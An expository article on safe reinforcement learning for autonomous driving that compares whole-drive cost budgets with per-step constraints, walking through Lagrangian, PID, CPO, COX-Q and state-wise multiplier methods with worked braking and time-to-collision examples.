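# Long-Horizon and Immediate Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving

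## How a driving policy learns, and the two kinds of safety limit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. In autonomous driving, the program controls a car, usually a simulated one, and the score rises as the car makes progress towards its destination. The approach doesn't need a large collection of labelled examples of good driving. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this is why it is popular in systems that go straight from sensor data to steering and throttle. However, the program learns which actions are bad by taking them. Safe reinforcement learning methods add explicit limits on dangerous behaviour. Some limits cap the expected danger over a whole drive, and others forbid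 danger at each moment.

Large-scale trial and error on public roads would endanger people, so most of the research uses simulators. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator of the same name that builds road maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, or imports recorded traffic. It models the car's chassis and wheels with a physics engine. SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator in which the user sets the roads, vehicle types, traffic density and departure times. The lightweight simulator highway-env moves its vehicles by simple formulas for position and speed and leaves out most of the physics.

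### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a car chooses its steering and acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Its *state* at each step comprises its own motion, the road and the other road users. MetaDrive's standard description of the state has 240 laser-style distance readings that reach 50 metres; the car's steering, heading, speed and distance to the road edges; and the relative positions of the next checkpoints on its route. An *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. MetaDrive's *Action and Policy* explains that the first number scales the maximum steering angle, and the second scales the engine force if positive and the brake force if negative. The *policy*, here a neural network whose weights change during training, maps what the car observes to an action. An *episode* is one drive, which ends with arrival, a crash or a time limit.

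The interval between decisions is a design choice. A driving simulator from Emerge Lab uses 0.1-second steps, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) uses 0.2-second steps in SUMO.

After each step the simulator returns a *reward*. Li and colleagues give the car one point for each metre of progress along its lane, plus 0.1 points times its speed as a fraction of the 80 km/h maximum. On the last step of an episode, the car gets 10 points for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road.

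Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight lane towards a stopped vehicle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². The car covers 2 metres between decisions, and one step of full braking reduces its speed by 0.6 m/s. Its laser readings reach 50 metres, so if it holds its speed, it first detects the stopped vehicle 2.5 seconds before impact. On MetaDrive's scale, the car earns about 2.09 points for each step at constant speed and only about 0.03 less for a step of full braking. The crash penalty is 5 points, which the car earns in roughly a quarter of a second of driving. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the episode, so the car forfeits everything it would have earned afterwards.

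How heavily those later earnings count depends on the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the *value* of a state, V(s), is the return that the policy can expect from that state onwards. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At ten steps a second, a point that the car will earn 10 seconds from now then counts for 0.37, and a point 30 seconds away for 0.05.

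### Actor, critic and proximal policy optimization

The reward for a single step reveals little about whether braking now was right, because the consequence of braking late arrives many steps afterwards. *Actor-critic* methods deal with the delay by training two networks. The actor is the policy; in the driving system of Hu and colleagues it takes in the state and puts out a steering angle and an accelerator value. The critic takes in the same state and estimates its value. After each step the method compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

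δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Suppose the critic put the value of the old state at 50, the step earned 2 points, and the new state has a value of 51. Then δ = 2 + 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 2.49, and the action did better than expected. If the car instead holds its speed and arrives in a state that the critic puts at 30, because collisions often follow from it, δ is −18.3. The bad mark comes well before the impact. It comes only if the critic has already learned that such states end badly, however, and the critic learns this from episodes in which they did.

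Proximal policy optimization (PPO), proposed by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, uses these comparisons to change the policy. The actor outputs a probability distribution, for example a mean and a spread for the acceleration, and draws its action from it. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and computes an *advantage* A for each action by adding up the values of δ from that step onwards with shrinking weights. It then adjusts the network to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip function holds ρ between the two bounds. This makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. With ε = 0.2, there is no incentive to raise a good action's probability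 further once it has grown by 20 per cent. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes. The negative average came from one task in which the policy ended up worse than random. Clipping keeps learning stable, but it limits only how far one update moves the policy, and a small update can still make the car brake too late.

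### Cost and the constrained Markov decision process

A designer can put safety into the reward, as MetaDrive does with its 5-point crash penalty. The designer must then decide before training how heavily to weigh a collision against metres of progress, and nobody knows the right weight at that stage. By contrast, highway-env's designers do not want to reward a safe following distance explicitly, according to its documentation. They expect the policy to learn one because the vehicle in front could brake at any time. It may well do so, but it has to hit some braking vehicles first.

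Safe reinforcement learning usually records unsafe events as a *cost*, a number kept separate from the reward. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists a default cost of 1 for hitting a vehicle, person or object or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. In the safe-driving benchmark of Li and colleagues, a collision does not end the episode and each time step of contact adds a cost of 1, so a long scrape along a parked vehicle can accumulate a higher cost than a brief hard impact.

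The standard model of a learning problem without costs is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within every limit. Each limit usually applies to the expected total cost of following the policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999.

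Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set beside it a stricter variant, in which the limit applies to the cost of every single step. With b for the budget of a whole episode and d for the limit on one step, the two conditions are:

| | Long-horizon constraint | Immediate constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b | cₜ ≤ d at every step t |
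| Scope | the average over all drives that the policy might produce | each step of each drive |
| Effect of a single bad step | acceptable if the average stays within b | the policy fails |

Authors use different names for these two kinds of limit. Hu and colleagues call them long-term and short-term constraints. Zhao and colleagues call the per-step kind state-wise, and Kushwaha and colleagues call it instantaneous.

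The E in the left-hand condition stands for an expectation, so the long-horizon constraint is much more permissive than the per-step one when the cost only marks collisions. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the drive. Ignoring discounting, a budget of b = 0.1 then allows a policy that crashes on one drive in ten, while a per-step limit of d = 0 rules out any policy that ever crashes. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the best policy in a constrained process may have to choose randomly between actions to use exactly its full budget. For example, if a bold merge has an expected cost of 0.2 and waiting has none, a budget of 0.1 allows the bold merge half the time.

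Discounting loosens the long-horizon constraint further. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision 30 seconds into the drive adds only 0.05 to the discounted total, so costs late in a long trip may barely count toward the budget, even if the budget is formally correct. Li and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by limiting the episode's accumulated cost.

For the immediate constraint, a cost that becomes 1 only when the car hits the stopped vehicle comes too late to prevent the crash, so designers limit a quantity that changes beforehand. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a minimum distance to other vehicles, which must hold at every step. Whether a given distance is enough depends on speed and braking, and therefore on how far ahead the check extends. Because nobody can predict other drivers perfectly, Isele and colleagues count a policy as safe if the probability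 that the car enters a dangerous state at any step stays below a small number δ (unrelated to the critic's δ above).

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Training produces a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂, … πₙ, and only the last one goes into the finished car. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, which requires only the final policy to respect the limit, from safety during training, which requires every policy in the sequence to respect it. Isele and colleagues aim for safety during training. Hu and colleagues object that when a method limits only the expected cost, its guarantee holds only after training has converged, so the car is unprotected while it learns.

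The benchmark of Li and colleagues shows that a clean training record is poor evidence that the finished policy is safe, and that a good policy may have crashed many times in training. One of their learners used soft actor-critic, another actor-critic algorithm, with the cost subtracted from the reward. It learned fastest of all the methods they compared, and its policy reached the destination in 80 per cent of test drives, but its cost per episode peaked while it was improving most quickly. Another method learned only from about 36,000 recorded steps of human driving. It had no collisions in training because it did no driving then. Its policy had the highest average cost of the seven methods, 6.82 per test episode, although with a wide spread between runs, and reached the destination in only 11 per cent of drives. Li and colleagues also trained PPO on small sets of maps and found that the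 cost could be low on the training maps and high on new ones.

The natural unit for counting safety failures during training is the *unsafe training episode*, an episode with at least one violation while the policy is still learning. This count can differ between policies with the same total cost. Ten episodes with one step of contact each have the same total cost as one episode with ten such steps, but they count as ten unsafe episodes instead of one.

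Trial and error makes safety during training the harder of the two goals. An untrained policy has not learned to brake for the stopped vehicle, and the randomness that lets it discover better driving also makes it try worse driving. The critic cannot lower its value estimate for late braking until some late braking has ended in a collision. The learner also has to estimate the expected cost from drives, so corrections tend to come after violations.

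According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that keep every intermediate policy safe have one of two drawbacks. Some restrict the policy to behaviours that the designer already knows are safe, which requires a great deal of prior knowledge about the environment. Others start with a safe policy and extend it only as far as the information collected so far justifies. These need less prior knowledge but explore even more cautiously. Such methods may be the only option on a real vehicle because, as Isele and colleagues observe, even a single failure is often unacceptable. How much a failure should count in a simulator, where it injures nobody, is a separate question.

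## Limiting expected cost over a whole drive

The usual way to enforce a long-horizon constraint is to turn it into a penalty whose weight changes during training. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost per drive. The learner then maximizes

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

where b is the budget and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets how many points of return one unit of cost is worth.

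A fixed λ would again require choosing the collision penalty before training, and the usable range can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a smaller safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred a huge cost, while with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

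### The method step by step

Each round of training with an adjustable λ has five steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and the cost of every step separately.
2. The program trains a cost critic, V_C(s), to predict the future cost of following the policy from state s.
3. It computes a cost advantage A_C for each action from the differences δ_C = c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s), just as it computes the reward advantage A.
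4. It updates the policy as in PPO, but with (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ) in place of A.
5. It compares the mean cost per episode in the batch with the budget and sets λ to max(0, λ + K(mean cost − b)), where K is a learning rate.

Suppose that as the car approaches a stopped vehicle, the cost critic predicts 0.05 collisions from the current state. The car holds its speed, no collision occurs at this step, and the critic predicts 0.30 from the next state. Then δ_C = 0 + 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.05 ≈ 0.25, so holding speed has made a collision more likely than the critic predicted. If holding speed also has a reward advantage of 0.5, the combined advantage is positive at λ = 1, which makes the action more probable, and negative at λ = 10, which makes it less probable.

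*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) trains separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier λ can change quickly, and each change would make a single critic for the combined score out of date. The method divides by 1 + λ because a large λ would otherwise change the network too much in one update. Hu and colleagues use two multipliers, one for each kind of constraint.

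Proofs that this method ends with a policy within the budget assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose a cautious policy has an expected return of 80 and never collides, while a fast one has an expected return of 100 and 0.05 expected collisions per drive. With a budget of 0.01 expected collisions per drive, the best mixture uses the fast policy on a random 20 per cent of drives. This uses exactly the budget (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01) and gives an expected return of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84.

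Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If every policy with the highest possible return exceeds the cost budget, then the best policy within the budget uses all of it. The proof starts with a policy that uses less than the full budget. Mixing in a little of the unconstrained best policy raises the return and can still keep the cost within the limit. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a neural network may not be able to represent the mixed policy.

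No value of λ makes the 20 per cent mixture the single best choice. If we leave out the constant λb, the fast policy scores 100 − 0.05λ and the cautious one scores 80, so they tie at λ = 400. Below 400 the learner should always drive fast, and above 400 it should always drive cautiously. At exactly 400, every mixture of the two policies has the same score.

Now suppose λ starts at 0, K = 1,000, and the learner immediately adopts whichever policy scores better. Each batch of fast driving exceeds the budget by 0.04 and raises λ by 40, so λ reaches 400 after ten batches. Each batch of cautious driving then lowers λ by 10. From then on, the learner runs about one fast batch for every four cautious ones. The long-run collision rate during training settles at the budget, but the finished car gets either the cautious policy or the fast one, which has five times the permitted collisions, depending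 on when training stops.

A real network takes time to change, which widens the swings. If it needs five more batches to start driving cautiously, λ reaches 600 by then and takes 20 batches of cautious driving to fall back to 400. Unsafe training episodes therefore tend to occur in clusters.

The example is a hard case because no useful policy lies between the two. If the learner could also choose a moderate policy that returns 92 with 0.01 expected collisions, that policy would have the highest score for every λ between 200 and 1,200. The learner could then settle on it, and λ would stop changing because its expected collisions equal the budget.

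### Proportional and integral corrections

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation with control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats that correct errors by feedback. The update in step 5 adds up all past excesses over the budget, which makes it an *integral* controller. Such a controller acts late because λ still includes the total of earlier violations after the cost has fallen back to the budget.

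The two-policy example shows what is missing. Let p be the share of fast drives, and suppose that the learner adjusts p directly and gradually. Then p grows at a rate proportional to 20 − 0.05λ, and λ grows at a rate proportional to 0.05p − 0.01. Combining the two gives

p″ = −k(p − 0.2)

for some positive k. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so p swings around 0.2 and never settles. In the general analysis, the friction comes from curvature in the return and the cost, and here both are straight lines.

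The correction makes λ depend on the current excess as well as on the accumulated one:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The first, *proportional* term adds −mp′ to the spring equation, where m is positive. This acts as friction, so p now settles at 0.2. The last, *derivative* term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the budget, but does not respond when the cost falls. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary method.

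Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move around hazards, though none involve traffic. With the ordinary method, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. A larger K_I reduced the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the returns fell. A proportional term damped the cost over a wide range of K_I and kept the returns high, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

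*Saute RL* (2022) had less success with the same correction. On Car Goal, a navigation task from the same family, the mean cost per episode during training was 13.7 with the corrected multiplier, 16.7 with an ordinary one and 19.9 with no constraint. The paper reports no significant difference between the two multipliers across its tasks, despite considerable tuning.

Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to vehicles. Their simulated car gets more reward for staying close behind another car, whose speed varies at random. It is subject to a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a violation. The probability that the gap stays above 2 metres throughout 40 steps of 0.1 seconds must be at least 90 per cent in one experiment and 99.9 per cent in another.

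The stricter threshold exposes a flaw in the integral term. If an early policy is safe only half the time, one update adds 0.499 to the accumulated excess. Once the policy is perfectly safe, each update subtracts only 0.001, so undoing that one early update takes 499 more. Meanwhile, the car drives more cautiously than necessary. Peng, Mu and colleagues therefore use what they call integral separation, which stops the accumulation while the excess is large, slows it while the excess is moderate and lets it run normally only when the excess is small.

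They report that the method met the chance constraint and earned a higher reward than a fixed penalty or an ordinary multiplier. The car-following model has only three variables, the two speeds and the gap. The learner also knows the model's equations and practises inside it, running 4,096 simulated stretches per update, so the experiment gives little evidence about violations by a car that learns on the road. A longer paper, *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021), shows the same method steering a real mobile robot around a moving obstacle.

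### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues avoid the accumulated multiplier altogether. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), solves a small constrained problem at every update. It looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward advantage E[A], subject to two conditions:

J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ b

D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

Here πₖ is the current policy, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The left side of the first condition estimates the new policy's cost before that policy has driven, using only states that the current policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in its account of CPO that this type of estimate has the same value and slope as the true quantity at the current policy. The estimate is reliable only for policies close to the current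 one, so the second condition keeps the search close to the current policy, in a region called the trust region.

In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the return and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. Each update solves this simplified problem, which yields a new multiplier, and then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy both conditions. If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. In the two-policy example, it would start from cautious driving, raise the share of fast drives a little at a time and stop at 20 per cent if its estimates were exact.

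Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ b + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. For driving, the bound is far too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it allows an expected cost of about 14 above a budget of 0.01.

The measured results were much better than the bound. On simulated robots, CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and held it there, while a learned multiplier often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the multiplier kept the cost roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

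Later comparisons are less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a Safety Gym study in which simple multiplier methods did at least as well as CPO. In the Car Goal results of *Saute RL*, CPO had a mean cost of 16.8, about the same as the ordinary multiplier method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) applies the same kind of trust-region step to vehicles, with a risk function as the cost.

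CPO and the multiplier method both need an estimate of the expected cost, and that estimate is noisy when collisions are rare. Suppose a policy has exactly 0.01 expected collisions per drive and a batch contains 100 drives. About 37 per cent of batches will have no collision and about 26 per cent will have two or more, so the learner will often make the policy less or more cautious in response to chance.

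### The effects of averaging and discounting

A policy that meets its budget exactly may still be less safe than it appears. A multiplier depends only on the mean cost, so one violation in every episode has the same effect on it as ten violations in one episode out of ten, although the first pattern produces ten times as many unsafe episodes.

The size of the budget determines how much this matters. If each violation costs 1, every unsafe drive costs at least 1, so the mean cost can't be lower than the share of unsafe drives. A policy that meets a budget of 0.01 is therefore unsafe on at most 1 per cent of drives, whereas a budget of 10 permits a violation on every drive. The chance constraint of Peng, Mu and colleagues counts an unsafe stretch once, however many violations it contains, so it does distinguish the two patterns.

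Peng, Duan and colleagues say that with a limit on expected cost, the probability of violating the constraint is roughly 50 per cent. This is a fair estimate if the cost of a drive varies symmetrically around the budget, but not if the cost comes from rare collisions. In the two-policy example, the best mixture uses its whole budget, yet at least 99 per cent of drives have no collision.

A policy with a low mean cost can also produce a few very bad drives. In the Car Goal comparison, a method that penalizes the average of the worst outcomes had a mean cost of only 1.02. At least 90 per cent of its episodes had no cost, but the worst 1 per cent had a cost of 39 or more. The danger may also be concentrated in one kind of situation. If unprotected left turns occur on 5 per cent of drives and end in a collision one time in five, they alone use up a budget of 0.01 collisions per drive.

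Discounting can also give little weight to crashes late in a drive. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts for only about 5 per cent of its full cost. If a crash costs 1, a policy that crashes at that step on one drive in five has an expected discounted cost of 0.0098 and meets a limit of 0.01. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) end an episode at its first violation and give that violation a cost of 1. They interpret the discounted total as a time-discounted failure probability, which they say makes the limit easier to choose. For a long drive, this total is close to the actual failure probability only if failures happen early.

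Discounting mainly distorts the comparison with the budget. The cost critic still gives a crash ten steps away a weight of 0.90, so the last few actions before the crash receive most of the penalty they should. Stooke and colleagues therefore use the undiscounted cost of each episode to adjust λ. Raising γ to 0.999 would also help, since a crash 300 steps away would then have a weight of 0.74, but it would make the CPO bound about 100 times looser.

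### Changes in 2026: using the budget and exploring within it

Fan and colleagues replace the learned multiplier with one that they calculate from the current policy. Their update removes from the reward gradient (the direction of change that raises the return fastest) any part that would change the cost. It then adds a push towards the budget, which lowers the cost if the policy is over budget and raises it if the policy is under. This is equivalent to a multiplier of

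λ = (reward gradient · cost gradient)/|cost gradient|² + a correction proportional to J_C − b

In the two-policy example, the first term is 20 × 0.05/0.05² = 400, exactly the tie point, and the correction moves the share of fast drives to 20 per cent. The method keeps no accumulated total that could overshoot. The convergence proof assumes exact gradients, but the practical version estimates them. Fan and colleagues tested the method on one robot navigation task, where it earned more reward than two other methods and kept the cost closer to the limit. They did not test it on driving, where a rule that raises the cost whenever the policy is under budget would push a car that drove more safely than required towards more collisions.

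In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) present COX-Q, an algorithm they tested on driving. It restricts exploration in methods that reuse stored experience, such as soft actor-critic. Some of these methods deliberately try actions whose reward might be high, which can lead the car into danger. If the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q allows an exploratory change to an action only if the change doesn't raise the predicted cost or lower the predicted reward. If the predicted cost is below the limit, the change can go only as far as the remaining margin below the limit allows. COX-Q also uses several cost critics and can discard their lowest estimates, because methods that reuse stored experience tend to underestimate cost.

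The driving test used SMARTS, a traffic simulator, with three scenarios: overtaking on a two-lane highway, an intersection and a T-junction, the last two without traffic lights. Each collision, road departure or serious rule violation had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. Each method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. Each cell below gives the number of collisions and road departures during training, excluding the first 5,120 steps, followed by the number of test collisions.

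| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a proportional-integral-derivative multiplier | 3,697 / 331 | 4,969 / 183 | 5,513 / 195 |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 1,570 / 194 | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 1,544 / 186 | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC (exploration without a cost limit) | 3,215 / 97 | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 |
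| COX-Q | 1,665 / 99 | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 |

Across the three scenarios, COX-Q had 57 per cent fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC. It had 16 per cent more than CAL, although its finished policies collided less often than CAL's in every scenario. ORAC's low collision count in overtaking is misleading, because its car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 test drives, while COX-Q's car never ran out of time.

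Li, Kooij and Spaan trained each method only once in SMARTS, so the smaller differences may be chance. PPO was also at a disadvantage because it discards its experience after each batch and needs more steps to learn. None of the methods came near the limit. COX-Q's mean undiscounted cost per test drive was 0.07 at the intersection, seven times the limit, and about 0.5 in overtaking.

In their robot navigation tests, which used ten runs per method, the restrictions on exploration made little difference. Costs were rare, and the critics underestimated them early in training, so the learner exceeded the cost limit while its predicted cost was still below it. Collisions in ordinary driving are also rare. The overtaking scenario produced the most test collisions for every method. Li, Kooij and Spaan attribute this to the traffic model, in which other vehicles change lanes instantly and without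 signalling.

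## Limiting the next action, and how far ahead to look

A budget for the whole drive does not settle whether the car should brake now. An immediate constraint does, but designers use the term for three different requirements:

- the car is not violating a limit now;
- the car will not violate a limit within the next n steps;
- the next action leaves the car in a *recoverable state*, from which some sequence of actions avoids every later violation.

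The car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The stopped vehicle is now 30 metres ahead, and traffic fills the next lane. Stopping from speed v at a deceleration a takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres, here 3.3 seconds and 33.3 metres. Even if the car brakes fully from this moment, it hits the vehicle after about 2.3 seconds, at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 6.3 m/s.

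There is no contact now, so the car meets the first requirement. It also meets the second if the look-ahead window is five steps, or 0.5 seconds, because it covers only 10 metres in that time at constant speed and 9.25 metres under full braking. Only the recoverability requirement identifies the danger. A car that waited for the collision to appear in its five-step window would hold its speed until the gap was 10 metres and then hit the vehicle at 16.7 m/s. (Hu and colleagues also predict five steps in their method for combining both kinds of constraint.)

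A longer window solves the problem, but the length it needs depends on which actions the prediction assumes. If the prediction assumes constant speed, the window must include the collision while the gap is still at least 33.3 metres. The car covers that distance in 1.67 seconds, or 17 steps, and the window needs one more step because the car moves 2 metres between decisions. If the prediction assumes full braking, the window must be twice as long, about 3.3 seconds, because a car that starts braking at 33 metres touches the other vehicle just before it would have stopped.

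*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a procedure that connects the three requirements. It begins with every state that is safe now. Each round removes the states from which the policy's action leads to an unsafe or already removed state. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the policy avoids violations for at least n steps. States that are never removed are safe indefinitely under that policy, and Guan and Li call them its feasible set. If each round considers the best available action instead of the policy's own, the procedure ends with the full set of recoverable states. In the example, the state with a 30-metre gap is removed in the 23rd round.

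This procedure assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. In traffic, the result also depends on what other drivers do, so whether a state is recoverable depends on what the designer assumes about them. Hardly any state in dense traffic is recoverable if a neighbouring car may swerve at any moment. Assuming that the neighbour will keep to its lane makes many more states recoverable, but leaves the autonomous car unprotected if the neighbour does swerve.

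### Why one time-to-collision threshold does not fit every speed

Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. For a stopped vehicle at distance d, this is d/v. Braking is enough if d is at least v²/(2a), so the time to collision must be at least

v/(2a)

The required time grows with speed, from 1.67 seconds at 20 m/s to 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s, so a fixed threshold is exactly right at only one speed. The table shows this for a threshold of 2 seconds, which fits a speed of 24 m/s.

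| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to collision needed | With a 0.5-second delay | Result of full, immediate braking at a time to collision of 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 0.83 s | 1.33 s | stops with 11.7 m to spare |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 1.67 s | 2.17 s | stops with 6.7 m to spare |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | hits the vehicle at 13.4 m/s |

In slow traffic, the 2-second threshold counts harmless driving as a violation, so the policy learns to leave unnecessary gaps. On a motorway, the car can satisfy the threshold until a crash is unavoidable.

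A delay τ between detecting the vehicle and braking increases the required distance by vτ and the required time to collision by τ. The required distance can then exceed the sensors' range. At MetaDrive's maximum speed of 80 km/h, the example car needs 41 metres to stop, or 52 metres with a half-second delay, but the laser readings reach only 50 metres.

Time to collision can also miss a danger. If two cars are travelling 5 metres apart in the same lane, both at 30 m/s, their closing speed is zero and their time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car does the same half a second later, the rear car needs a gap of 15 metres to avoid a collision.

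Some states are recoverable only if the car can steer as well as brake. Moving 2.5 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1.1 seconds at any speed, not counting the time needed to straighten up. At 20 m/s the car travels 22 metres in that time, so it could avoid the vehicle 30 metres ahead if the next lane were free. At 10 m/s, steering takes 11 metres and braking only 8.3. A threshold based on braking is therefore too strict at high speed when there is space to swerve, but that space may disappear within a second.

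A designer could replace the fixed threshold with a formula, but it would have to cover every road layout and combination of road users. Thresholds on predicted cost have a similar problem. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that they depend on engineering intuition and vary from task to task, and it calls finding the feasible states an open problem. The learning methods below estimate from experience which states are dangerous.

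### A separate multiplier for each state

The multiplier in the previous section is a single number, so it applies the same penalty weight on an empty road as behind a stopped vehicle. Suppose one drive in ten starts at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a stopped vehicle, and the rest start on an empty road. A policy that always hits the vehicle but never collides otherwise meets a budget of 0.1 expected collisions per drive, even though 40 metres is enough to stop.

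Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, apply the limit to each starting state separately. Their condition is V_C(s) ≤ d for every starting state s from which some policy can meet it, where V_C(s) is the expected discounted future cost. The multiplier becomes a function λ(s), which a neural network computes from the state. The learner stores its experience as soft actor-critic does, and it trains two reward critics and a cost critic. The policy then minimizes the average of

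−V(s) + λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)

while the multiplier network changes its weights to increase the same quantity. This raises λ(s) where the predicted cost is above the limit and lowers it where the predicted cost is below. In the example, the penalty grows for the start behind the stopped vehicle, where the discounted cost is about 0.82, and stays at zero for the empty road.

If the car started 30 metres behind the vehicle, with no room to steer, λ(s) would rise without bound because no policy could meet the limit. Ma and colleagues use the multiplier λ(s) to detect whether a state can be made safe. A multiplier of zero indicates a state safely inside the feasible region, a moderate one a state on its boundary, and a very large one a state that no policy can make safe. In practice, the designer has to choose the threshold above which a multiplier is treated as infinite. Their example is also an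 emergency stop, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². In this example, a constraint on the average over starting states fails to reproduce the boundary of the feasible region.

This method limits the predicted future cost from a state rather than the cost of the next step, so it covers a much longer period than a five-step window. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, a certain collision puts the predicted cost over the limit if it is less than about 229 steps, or 23 seconds, away. But a collision with a probability below 10 per cent never does, however close it is. Only a limit of zero would require the policy to avoid every possible violation.

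Ma and colleagues prove that if every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit in each one also meets it on average. They also claim, under convexity assumptions they admit may be strong, that the best return under their per-state constraint is at least as high as under the average one. Since a stricter constraint cannot raise the best possible return, the two returns must be equal where both results apply. Their experiments showed fewer violations and higher average rewards than earlier methods, but any gain in reward must come from better training rather than from the constraint.

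Like the single multiplier, the multiplier network oscillates, but more severely. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network generalizes, so raising the penalty for one dangerous state also raises it for safe states nearby. And as the policy changes, the car visits different states, and the network can lose the penalties it learned for hazards the car no longer meets.

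They replace the direct adjustment of the network's weights with a target value for each sampled state:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

Here F(s) is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit, and ρ is a penalty factor. The network then learns to reproduce these targets through supervised learning. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and ρ is 5. A dangerous state with a multiplier of 2 and a predicted cost of 0.5 gets a target of 2 + 5 × 0.4 = 4. A nearby safe state with a multiplier of 0.3 and no predicted cost gets a target of 0. Training on both states together corrects the spread of the penalty from the dangerous state to the safe one.

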